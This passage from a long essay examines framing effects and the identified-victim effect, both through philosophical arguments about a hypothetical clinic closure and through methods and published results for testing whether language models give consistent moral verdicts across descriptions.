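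Neither reason justifies the reversal. The gamble is equally fair under both descriptions, so fairness is a reason for both groups to choose it. Whether a programme kills people or fails to save them depends on what causes the deaths, and changing the verb doesn't change the cause. If readers of Program C suspect that the treatment is lethal, the description has left out a fact they need. Żuradzki's participants, who saw all four programmes, rated B as fairer than D, which suggests that the wording affected even their judgments of fairness. Their ratings of how many people the programmes would harm or kill did not differ significantly.

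### Reasons that one description brings out

José Luis Bermúdez, in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), defends some changes of preference even when the person knows that both descriptions fit the same act. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act in this case. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out a genuine reason, and that a person who ignored either would understand the choice less well. In the clinic case, one description might be "protecting patients who depend on us" and the other "spending public money where it does most good".

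*Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022) replies that Agamemnon has strong reasons on both sides and hasn't settled how they compare. It argues that this is a simpler and better way to represent him than these almost circular preferences. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* (2022), accept much of Bermúdez's conclusion but base it on the same idea. They reject completeness, the assumption that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or values them exactly equally. Step 4 relies on a similar assumption, since it rules out two acceptable verdicts.

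Values can be too imprecise to settle a choice. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a hat that someone values at somewhere between $10 and $20, but not at any exact figure. Suppose a councillor similarly thinks that saving a life justifies giving up between $2 million and $3 million of other services, so saving twelve lives justifies giving up between $24 million and $36 million. The councillor should keep the clinic open if closure would free $20 million and close it if closure would free $40 million. At $30 million, these values don't settle the choice. Freeing another $100,000 wouldn't settle it either, although it would if the two options were exactly equal in value. The councillor could therefore vote either way, and even vote differently after reading different briefings, without making a mistake.

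Values can also conflict. Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between caring for his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. His duties as a son conflict with his duties as a citizen, and he has no further principle that ranks them.

This is the most serious objection to the argument for invariance, but it justifies fewer shifts in verdict than it first seems to. If closure would cause 1,200 deaths, the councillor's own range runs from $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion, so no description could justify closing the clinic for $30 million. Repeated decisions can also leave the council worse off. Suppose it plans a closure that would free $30.1 million, then reads the life stories and cancels it. A year later it reads only the number and approves a closure that frees $30 million. Neither decision contradicts the council's values, but together they leave it with the same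 closure and $100,000 less.

Bermúdez's defence also applies to someone who can see the problem in both ways. Sher and McKenzie distinguish the description a person receives from how the person then thinks about the problem. A councillor with the flexibility Bermúdez admires would think about the twelve patients even after reading a number, and about the budget even after reading the stories, and so might well reach the same verdict from either briefing. A reader who thinks only about what the briefing mentions lacks the flexibility that was supposed to make a change of verdict rational.

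The disease problem is a special case because, as McKenzie and colleagues note, someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer the certain option or the gamble. That person may therefore choose A in one version and D in the other. A fairer test would make one option slightly better. If the certain option saved 210 people, the same person should choose it under both descriptions.

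Some writers reject invariance more broadly. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* denies that it is a general norm of rational behaviour, and Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, takes framing effects as a sign that human judgment is adaptive. But sensitivity to framing can serve people well in most conversations and still mislead a council about a particular clinic. It is safer to conclude only that a changed verdict is a mistake when the wording conveys no relevant information and the person's values settle the choice.

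### Twelve certain deaths and 12,000 small risks

In many comparisons between identified and statistical victims, the facts differ as well as the words. Consider three versions of the closure.

| Version | What closure does | What the council can know |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | Twelve particular patients will die. | The clinic has a list of their names. |
| Unknown victims | Twelve of 12,000 patients will die. | A blood test would show which twelve, but nobody has done it. |
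| Spread risk | Each of 12,000 patients faces a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death. | Nobody can know who will die, or how many. |

The expected number of deaths is twelve in all three versions, since 12,000 × 1/1,000 = 12. But in the last version, the chance of exactly twelve deaths is only about 11 percent. The number will nearly always fall between five and nineteen, and the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 164,000. Someone who judges policies only by expected deaths will give the same verdict each time. Anyone who gives a different verdict for spread risk is responding to a difference in the facts, so the change isn't a framing effect, although it could still be a moral mistake.

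Caspar Hare argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that it is right to do what has the best expected outcome for each person. Suppose closing the clinic would pay for services worth more to each of the 12,000 patients than avoiding a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If only one patient were involved, an adviser acting in her interest could recommend closure, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others. Closing the clinic for everyone has the same result as these separate decisions, so Hare would allow it, even though about twelve people would die. The argument doesn't apply when the twelve victims are known, because closure is plainly not best for them.

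Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve raise a powerful objection to this reasoning in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013). In the version with the untested blood samples, running the tests would give the council a list of twelve people who would die if the clinic closed. If the council would then keep the clinic open whichever names were on the list, it already knows that the tests would change its mind, so closing the clinic merely because it hasn't run them seems perverse. A defender of Hare can answer that each patient, given what anybody now knows, would still choose closure. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a policy by people's prospects beforehand or by what will happen to them.

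Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), also judges risks from each person's position beforehand, but applies this to cases where people's interests conflict. Contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. On Frick's version, the strength of a person's complaint depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Each of the twelve known patients can complain of certain death, which outweighs any other resident's complaint about missing out on a shorter bus route or a later library closing time. Under spread risk, the strongest complaint is about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. People accept similar risks for other benefits, so the case for closure is much stronger.

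Comparing complaints one by one can give terrible results when many people are at risk. Suppose the council can either save one known patient or remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of a million people. The patient has the strongest individual complaint, but saving that patient would leave about 1,000 others to die. Frick answers that individual complaints are only one part of morality, and that the total number of deaths can sometimes outweigh them. This avoids the terrible result, but the council then needs a way to weigh fairness to one person against the total, which comparing complaints doesn't provide.

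Norman Daniels doubts that philosophical argument will settle the matter. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), he imagines that five tablets could either cure one sick woman or protect five women, with one tablet each, who would otherwise face a one in five risk of death. One death is expected either way. Some people give priority to the sick woman, whose risk is concentrated, while others see no reason to, and Daniels thinks that reasonable people can hold either view. He concludes that public bodies should decide by a fair process, with public reasons and a chance to appeal. For the clinic, this would mean an open meeting where patients and other residents could challenge the council's reasoning.

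However, a fair process doesn't settle how its members should vote. A councillor who asks whether concentrated risk should count learns only that reasonable people disagree. The original problem can also recur, because the members have to read some description of the patients, and their decision may depend on which one they read.

John Taurek raises a more basic objection by questioning whether twelve deaths are worse than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He argues that each of the six stands to lose one life and that nobody suffers the five losses combined, so the larger total is not a worse loss for anyone.

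On this view, "twelve additional deaths" is misleading because it adds twelve separate losses into a total that no one experiences. The life stories describe the losses as they really occur. Taurek would compare each patient's death with what each other resident would gain, and would probably keep the clinic open unless someone else's life were at stake. If closing the clinic would save even one other resident, he might toss a coin to decide.

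The best-known reply to Taurek comes from Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon. If one person is in danger on each side, the two claims balance. If a second person is then added to one side and the right decision is still a coin toss, that person's presence has made no difference, and they can complain that nobody took their life into account. Taurek can answer that the coin toss gives the second person a chance, but it is the same chance the other person on that side already had. Most philosophers have found this answer too weak to justify tossing a coin between one life and a million. If they are right, a verdict should depend on the numbers even though no individual suffers the total.

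### Whether vivid detail distorts or informs

When two descriptions of the same facts lead to different verdicts, someone must still decide which verdict to trust. Sometimes one description makes a mistake easy to see. When Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices, most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Together, the options they preferred give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The options they rejected give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. Everyone who saw the combined figures chose the better pair. A table of all the council's health decisions might reveal a similar mistake, if it showed that a different set of clinics would save more people at the same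 cost.

Peter Singer would generally trust the table. *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) argues that many of our reactions to particular cases come from our evolutionary past, when people lived in small groups and faced nearby dangers, and that this origin gives us no reason to believe them. A death isn't worse because the victim is close or easy to picture. If closing the clinic would save thirteen similar people elsewhere, Singer's approach favours closing it, and the quality of the second official's writing doesn't change that.

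Paul Bloom makes a related case in *Against Empathy* (2016). He defines empathy as feeling what you think another person feels, and compares it to a spotlight that shows a few people brightly and leaves everyone else in the dark. The life stories draw attention to the twelve patients, while the residents who would use the new services appear only as a line in the accounts. On his view, the council should care about both groups, but work out what helps them most without trying to share each person's suffering.

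Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic and manual settings. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he argues that quick emotional reactions work well in situations that evolution, culture or experience has prepared us for, but badly on unfamiliar problems, where slow reasoning does better. Most people know how to respond to one breathless neighbour, but few have learned from experience how to divide a health budget among 20,000 people.

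Selim Berker replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that facts about how people reach a verdict can't show by themselves that it is unreliable. We first need to decide which features of a case matter morally. If closeness doesn't matter, reacting to it is a mistake, but that conclusion depends on a moral judgment, not on psychology. People's reactions to large numbers also have psychological causes, so if sympathy for one patient is suspect because of where it comes from, indifference to the thousandth is suspect too.

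Singer's most famous argument also relies on a concrete case. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) asks what you should do if you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that you should wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer then argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries should give up similar comforts to save strangers abroad. The pond case persuades readers to accept a demand that they probably would not have accepted from a general statement about charitable duties.

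Martha Nussbaum thinks that public decisions need this kind of imagination. *Poetic Justice* (1995) discusses Sissy Jupe, a schoolgirl in Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*. Her teacher wants her to admire the fact that only twenty-five people a year starve in a town of a million. She answers that it must be just as hard on those who starve, however many others there are. In this case, thinking concretely about the people who die corrects a distortion that came from the statistic.

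A detailed description can also contain practical information. A councillor who reads about the bus driver's monthly appointment might ask whether a visiting nurse could adjust his medicine after the clinic closes. If so, his death is avoidable, and the bare number left out a better option. But Nussbaum's approach is hard to apply to large groups, because nobody can describe 20,000 residents in the detail that a few pages allow for twelve patients. A council that tries to imagine everyone affected will end up imagining the people somebody chose to write about. It could at least ask for equally detailed accounts of a few people who would benefit from closure.

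Feeling may be evidence in one part of a judgment and a distortion in another. In Nichols and Knobe's example, someone deciding whether a poem is moving has to rely on the feelings it gives them but set aside their affection for the friend who wrote it. In the clinic case, the councillor can learn something about the harm from feeling distress at what a severe asthma attack is like, but not from feeling extra concern for the asthmatic mother because she resembles the councillor's sister. Nichols and Knobe also point out that a judgment produced by distorting emotion could still be true. Discovering the distortion removes a reason for believing the judgment but doesn't show that the opposite judgment is correct.

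### Revising principles and verdicts together

Neither general principles nor verdicts on cases can always take priority. Mandelbaum and Ripley discuss the rule that nobody is responsible for an action that something else determined. The rule seems right when a stranger knocks your arm and you spill your coffee, but much less plausible when you pour the coffee on someone for fun and then blame the laws of nature. The second case is a reason to narrow the rule, but someone with a strong enough argument for the rule could keep it and give up the verdict that you are responsible for pouring the coffee.

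Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and John Rawls applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from considered judgments, which people make under good conditions. Rawls leaves out those made when people are upset, frightened, or stand to gain. People then look for principles that explain the remaining judgments, and where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever has less support.

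Suppose a councillor believes that a death counts the same however it is described, yet favours closure after reading the bare number and opposes it after reading the life stories. The councillor can first add the patients' ages and dependants to the shorter briefing. If the verdicts now agree, the councillor was responding to those facts and must decide whether they ought to matter. If the verdicts still differ, the councillor can read an equally vivid account of residents who would benefit from the new services. If that reverses the verdict again, the original opposition to closure probably depended on whose story came last, and deserves little weight.

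The councillor may still be opposed, and may then find that the objection was always to the deaths falling on twelve people who had no chance of escaping them. That suggests a new principle, that concentrated risks count for more than spread ones. But the principle also has to give acceptable answers in other cases, such as a choice between saving one known patient and protecting a million people from a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If the councillor can't accept about 1,000 expected deaths to save one patient, the principle has to limit how much extra weight concentrated risks get.

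Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs fit together doesn't make them true if there was no reason to believe them in the first place. A set of prejudices can be coherent. Daniels answers in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979) that people should consider their principles and verdicts alongside rival moral theories and what psychology has found about how judgments arise. On this view, evidence that a photograph or a change of verb alters people's verdicts is a reason to trust some of those verdicts less.

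Even this wider method may not lead everyone to the same principles. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people want their preferences not to depend on framing, even when they don't know how to achieve this. But McKenzie and colleagues report that recent participants often did not think it unreasonable to answer differently when the description changed, and that arguments for and against invariance hardly changed their views. Two careful councillors could therefore reach different principles about the clinic, with one giving extra weight to the twelve known patients and the other counting only expected deaths. Each would still have to give the same verdict on both briefings if the relevant facts matched, unless that councillor's values left the choice open.

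## What a valid test needs

To test whether a model gives the same verdict on both clinic briefings, a tester first needs to make sure that the relevant facts in them match. The tester also has to rule out other influences on the model's answers, such as chance and the order of the options. At least two published findings about the moral views of models depended heavily on such influences.

### Keeping the facts the same

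The tester first makes the outcome, its probability and the options the same in both briefings. Both say that exactly twelve patients will certainly die if the clinic closes, and that the clinic has a list of their names. "Exactly" matters because some readers take "twelve" to mean at least twelve. Both also give the patients' ages and dependants and say what the council will buy with the savings. Finally, both say that the council can only close the clinic or keep it open, so that neither suggests a third option such as a visiting nurse.

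The tester then changes only one feature. In a test of vividness, both briefings state that the patients will die short of breath, but only one describes the scene. Vivid detail might matter only when the reader knows who the patient is, so to check this the tester needs all four combinations of vivid or plain with identified or unidentified. Changing the number of deaths also changes the outcome, so it tests scope sensitivity instead.

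People who didn't write the descriptions should check that the concrete and abstract versions give the same facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them in eleven ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewrites and found that all of them kept the central conflict, but only 94 percent passed every check. The failures included changes of tone, which would spoil a test of vividness.

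The model must also get the same facts from both briefings. To check this, the tester asks it in a separate session how many people will die, how certain this is and what the savings will buy. If the model answers "twelve" after one briefing and "several" after the other, a change in verdict may come from a reading error. The session is separate because asking these questions before the verdict could draw attention to the number of deaths and change the result.

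### Wording, length and the order of options

The life stories are longer than the bare number and use different words, so the clinic test needs several versions of the shorter briefing.

| Version of the briefing | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bare number, repeated word for word | Chance |
| Bare number, paraphrased | Chance and sensitivity to ordinary rewording |
| Bare number, with several paragraphs about the building and its opening hours | The effect of length and irrelevant detail |
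| Bare number, with "keep open" listed before "close" | The effect of option order |
| Life stories, with the same facts | The effect of concrete description, together with any of the effects above |

Option order can make a model seem to have a moral preference that it lacks. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study by Takemoto that gave models the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. Takemoto had reported that most models, like people, preferred to save the larger group. But in the dilemmas that tested group size, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favour the larger group 75 percent of the time. It would also seem to prefer pets to people, because Case 1 spared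 the pets about three times as often as the people.

One small model, Llama 2 7B, behaved much like this. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios, nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed, because it now chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

They then balanced the positions and tried larger models. Llama 3.1 70B changed 19.8 percent of its answers when the labels became letters, 19.3 percent when the two cases swapped places, and 10.9 percent when a pair of vertical bars separated the instructions from the cases. It gave the same answer across all 16 formats in only 12.6 percent of scenarios.

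To check whether the models understood the task, Oh and Demberg also gave them an easy choice between killing people and sparing them. With the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", the 70B model chose correctly 99 percent of the time on average. With letters as labels, Llama 2 7B chose correctly only 51 percent of the time, which is about chance, so its answers to dilemmas in that format can't be used as evidence of its moral verdicts.

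A trivial change can alter a model's verdict when it rates two options almost equally, so Oh and Demberg's results don't quite establish their conclusion that even the larger models can't reason reliably about dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were roughly twice as likely to flip in dilemmas where the model already gave varied answers to the unchanged text. A good set of test cases therefore includes some easy ones, such as a closure that would cause one death but fund services that save hundreds of people.

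### Refusals, repetition and timing

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. They asked each model 1,000 times whether the user should pull the lever in the trolley problem, which diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. o1-mini said yes 99.2 percent of the time and GPT-4o 41.5 percent. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge, o1-mini said yes 40.1 percent of the time and GPT-4o never did.

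Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment with four models and then varied the prompt, collecting 100 answers for each version. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of pulling the lever.

| Model | Original prompt | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Dilemma described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
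|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

In Himmelreich's test, GPT-4o answered no to the original prompt only 17 percent of the time, and 69 percent of its replies were refusals or gave no clear answer. In the original experiment, it had answered no 30.7 percent of the time and refused or avoided a clear answer 27.8 percent, so refusals and unclear answers accounted for a little under half of its gap with o1-mini. In the clinic test, a distressing briefing might likewise produce more refusals, which would look like a change of judgment if the tester counted only recommendations to close.

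Himmelreich also points out that GPT-4o-mini favours pulling the lever although it isn't a reasoning model. This is weaker evidence against the original claim than it seems, because GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91 percent of the time when Himmelreich reworded the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o said yes to the reworded question only 1 percent of the time, so GPT-4o's answers to the full description are better evidence.

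The footbridge result partly held. When the dilemma was described in full, o3-mini favoured pushing in 71 percent of its answers and o3 in 43 percent, while the two models without reasoning never did. On the original prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 86 percent of the time. But the full description, as Himmelreich prints it, also drops a request to state the number of deaths, so two changes could explain the difference. Whether an act is permissible is also a different question from whether someone should do it. GPT-4o-mini called pushing permissible 92 percent of the time but, on the original prompt, recommended it only 7 percent of the time, and a person could consistently hold both views.

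Himmelreich also checked the replies for signs of misunderstanding. In 0.3 percent of cases, GPT-4o answered as if all six people would die if nobody pushed. Some replies combined "yes" with the number of deaths that would follow from "no", but the prompt hadn't specified which number to give. Checking replies for factual errors can therefore reveal a badly worded question as well as a misunderstanding.

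GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30 percent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 percent of the time nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software around the model. If a tester had used the bare-number version on the first date and the life-story version on the second, this drift would have looked like an effect of the description. The safest method is to send all versions in random order over the same period, each in a fresh session.

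Repeating each question more times lets the test detect smaller shifts. If a model chooses an option with probability p, the share of n answers that choose it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.5, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 answers and 5 with 100.

Giving the model each briefing in a separate session shows whether the description changes the verdict when the model can't compare the two. People asking for advice usually provide only one description. The tester can also put both briefings in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each, but the model may then notice that the facts match and answer consistently. The tester needs to report results for the two methods separately, because a model could give consistent verdicts when it sees both briefings and still give different advice to two officials who each show it only one. This also applies to tests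 of human participants, whom Sauter and Schirmer surveyed as well as models.

### Checking the answer format with negation

Elkins and Chun used their test with "should" and "should not" on 16 models and 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields such as medicine, finance and military life. The test is a useful check on the answer format because agreeing with one sentence logically requires disagreeing with the other. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. If disagreeing with "should not" counts as favouring the robbery, commercial models from the United States favoured it 40 percent of the time with "should" and 98 percent of the time with "should not".

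Two people read 198 of the replies. Only one reply clearly described the action as permissible but not required, which is the only view that would justify rejecting both sentences. In 13 percent of these replies, the explanation contradicted the model's choice to agree or disagree.

Elkins and Chun measured each model's instability as the gap between its highest and lowest rates of favouring the action across all wordings. This gap is nearly always above zero because chance makes some rates higher than others. They therefore simulated 2,000 sets of answers for each model, assuming that wording had no effect. Each of the 16 models showed a larger gap than any of its simulations. Subtracting the gap expected from chance made little difference for most models, but reduced the figure for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.18 to 0.07.

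Even this test doesn't isolate negation completely, because two of the four wordings also mentioned a goal, as in saving the daughter even if it means robbing the store. Elkins and Chun don't attribute the effects of these two wordings to negation, but the ranking of models combines all four wordings.

Yes-or-no questions have a further weakness, because a model's answer can depend on the wording and order of the options as well as on its moral verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million answers. The models were asked whether they approved of an action and, in a separate session, whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without built-in reasoning, leaned heavily towards "no". Its apparent support for an action changed by 91 percentage points between the two questions when "yes"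 was listed first, and by 49 when "no" was listed first. The average of these, 70 points, is the effect of the word itself, and half the difference, 21 points, is the effect of its position.

GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias on the same test, with a change of only 8 points. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model showed a 42-point tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed. An opposite bias towards the word "no" had probably offset this tendency in the yes-or-no format.

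A bias of this kind affects both clinic briefings, so it doesn't necessarily create a false difference between them. But it can hide a real one, because a model that answers "no" to nearly everything will do so after both briefings. Huang addressed this by letting models answer in their own words and having another model sort the replies. About 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies committed to one course of action. Two sorting models from different families never classified the same reply as opposite decisions, and disagreed only about whether 159 replies had reached a decision. Elkins and Chun also had trouble sorting undecided replies. Their automated judge was nearly as good as people at recognising clear support and opposition, but never used the categories for hedging and refusal. People should therefore check the replies that seem undecided.

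### Mean shift, flip rate and noise floor

Suppose the tester has N matched pairs. For pair i, let cᵢ be the average verdict after the concrete description and aᵢ the average after the abstract one. The verdict can be a rating, a sum of money or the share of answers that choose a particular option.

mean shift = [(c₁ − a₁) + (c₂ − a₂) + … + (c_N − a_N)] / N

flip rate = (number of pairs on which the preferred option changes) / N

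noise floor = (number of abstract descriptions on which a paraphrase changes the preferred option) / N

excess flip rate = flip rate − noise floor

In an invented example, a tester writes 100 matched pairs of descriptions, each pair about a different public service, and records the option the model chooses most often after each description. The preferred option changes in 20 pairs. In 15 of them the concrete description moves the model towards keeping the service, and in the other five towards closing it. Paraphrasing the abstract description changes the preferred option in eight cases.

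The flip rate is 20 percent and the noise floor is 8 percent, so the excess flip rate is 12 points. If "keep" counts as 1 and "close" as 0, the net shift is (15 − 5) / 100, or 10 points towards keeping services.

An exact sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. If the descriptions did not tend to push verdicts either way, each flipped verdict would be like a coin toss. The probability of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is 21,700 / 1,048,576, or about 0.021. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.04, which is fairly weak evidence that the shift has a direction.

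The sign test doesn't compare the 20 flips under the concrete description with the eight under the paraphrase. To compare them, the tester needs to know which services flipped only under the concrete description and which flipped only under the paraphrase. The tester also needs to know the direction of the paraphrase flips, because if seven of the eight went towards keeping the service, ordinary rewording would have produced a net shift of 6 points by itself.

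The 100 pairs also have to be different cases. Asking about one clinic 100 times gives a precise answer about that clinic but little information about other closures. For this reason, Huang has more than a million answers but calculates uncertainty from the number of dilemmas.

The noise floor varies between models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to their dilemmas, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, and 7.5 percent of verdicts flipped. They judged this to be within the range of the models' self-disagreement on unchanged dilemmas. But for GPT-4.1, the edits flipped 7.3 percent of verdicts, while self-disagreement was 3.9 percent. Self-disagreement also meant that three answers were not all the same, and three answers have more chances to differ than the two compared for a flip. The small edits therefore probably had some effect on GPT-4.1. A tester should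 calculate the noise floor separately for each model, using the same method as for the flip rate.

### Shifts that an average can hide

If the 20 flips in the invented example had split evenly between the two directions, the net shift would be zero even though the description had changed a fifth of the verdicts. Elkins and Chun found partial cancellation in a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. When "should" became "should not", support for firing rose from 50 to 88 percent among American commercial models and fell from 48 to 25 percent among Chinese ones. The simple average of the two changes is a rise of only 7.5 points.

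In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns by asking models which of two groups to save, such as young or old people, and adding a short cue in favour of one group or the other. They varied the group sizes from one to ten, used both option orders and repeated each comparison eight times. The cues moved choice rates by 15.0 points on average, while asking the original question again moved them by only 1.1. In 44 percent of the conditions where a model had seemed neutral, it was significantly easier to push one way than the other.

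The clinic test can do the same by adding a version with life stories of residents who would benefit from the new services. If stories about patients move the model towards keeping the clinic and stories about these residents move it equally far towards closure, the model responds to vivid accounts in general. If only the patients' stories have an effect, the model may give special weight to people who would lose something.

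Answers near the end of a scale can hide a shift even in a single case. Huang describes the probability that a model chooses an option as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's leaning, estimated from separate ratings, m is the push from the form of the question, and s describes how gradually its choices change as its leaning grows. Suppose that m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. If the model has no leaning, reversing the push changes the probability from 62 to 38 percent. If its leaning is 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1, the same reversal changes the probability only from 99 to 97 percent.

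Huang found examples of both situations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias from the answer word, so it was probably robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the fitted model, the average was small because large pulls in opposite directions cancelled out. One of Raiyan's models almost always gave $5, which poses a similar problem because no description could have raised the gift.

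For the clinic, a tester can raise or lower the savings until the model recommends closure about half the time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the savings needed are $30 million after the bare number and $36 million after the life stories. The life stories then affect the model's advice as much as $6 million of other services would. At savings of $5 million, the same model might recommend keeping the clinic open every time after either briefing, so the tester would see no shift.

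## Allocation experiments: one described child against millions in need

Most of the evidence on the identifiable victim effect in language models comes from Raiyan, who questioned 16 models from nine companies in March and April 2026. In the first seven of ten experiments, Raiyan told each model that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The model then read about one child or about millions of hungry people, chose how much to give, and rated its reactions, such as how upsetting it found the situation. The last three experiments asked for money for medical treatment instead. All the donations were hypothetical. Across the ten experiments, 51,955 answers were clear enough to use.

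### The average gap and the models behind it

In the basic experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the identified child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The effect size (d) was 0.223, which Raiyan describes as about twice the human effect.

Raiyan treats the human figure in that comparison, 0.10, as the average for studies with a single victim. But the abstract of Lee and Feeley's review, *The identifiable victim effect*, reports an average correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.10, across all 41 studies. Lee and Feeley also found that the effect is reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when the appeal shows a photograph of a child in poverty. The human average for appeals like Rokia's may therefore be higher than 0.10, although Maier and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the original experiment.

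The figure for models is also uncertain. Raiyan's appendix splits the same 3,726 answers by temperature, and the gap was 30 cents (d = 0.24) at zero and 12 cents (d = 0.10) at 0.7. More than three-quarters of the answers came from the higher setting, so combining the two gives a d of only about 0.13. Raiyan's pooled figure weights each model equally, which may explain part of the difference.

The models also vary widely around the average. In this selection from Raiyan's results, a positive d means the model gave more to the child.

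| Model | Gift to child | Gift to statistical victims | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | no spread in answers |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
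| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $3.15 | $3.30 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Kimi K2.5 had the largest effect, but it comes from only 35 answers. GPT-5.2, at the other end of the range, gave the child 40 cents more at temperature zero and a dollar less at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B switched the other way, giving the child less at temperature zero and more at 0.7. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured the statistical victims by five cents, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it only weakly supports Raiyan's claim that this model reverses the effect.

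Repeating each question added less information than the number of answers suggests. At the higher temperature, most models gave 50 answers about children and 50 about statistics, apparently ten for each of five wordings. All but one of the average gifts at this setting are multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if a model gave the same whole-dollar answer to a given wording all ten times. For example, if GPT-OSS-120B always gave the child $5 and gave $5, $3, $2, $2 and $2 for the five wordings of the statistics, repeating each answer ten times would exactly reproduce its average gift of $2.80 for the statistics and its d of 2.64.

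If so, 50 answers are no more informative than five. Counting each wording once gives a p-value of about 0.06 for GPT-5.2's one-dollar reversal at the higher temperature.

### Differences between the two appeals

Jenni and Loewenstein define the identifiable victim effect as a willingness to spend more on identified victims than on an equal number of statistical ones. The basic experiment compares one hungry child with millions of hungry people, so its two descriptions differ in outcome as well as wording.

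The two appeals also keep a difference that Hart and colleagues criticised in the original experiment. Only the text about Rokia describes how a donation would help, and it includes a promise that the money will change her life for the better. After either appeal, the prompt refers to what the model has learned about how its money will be used, although the statistics contain nothing about this. A donor who cares about results therefore has some reason to prefer giving to Rokia.

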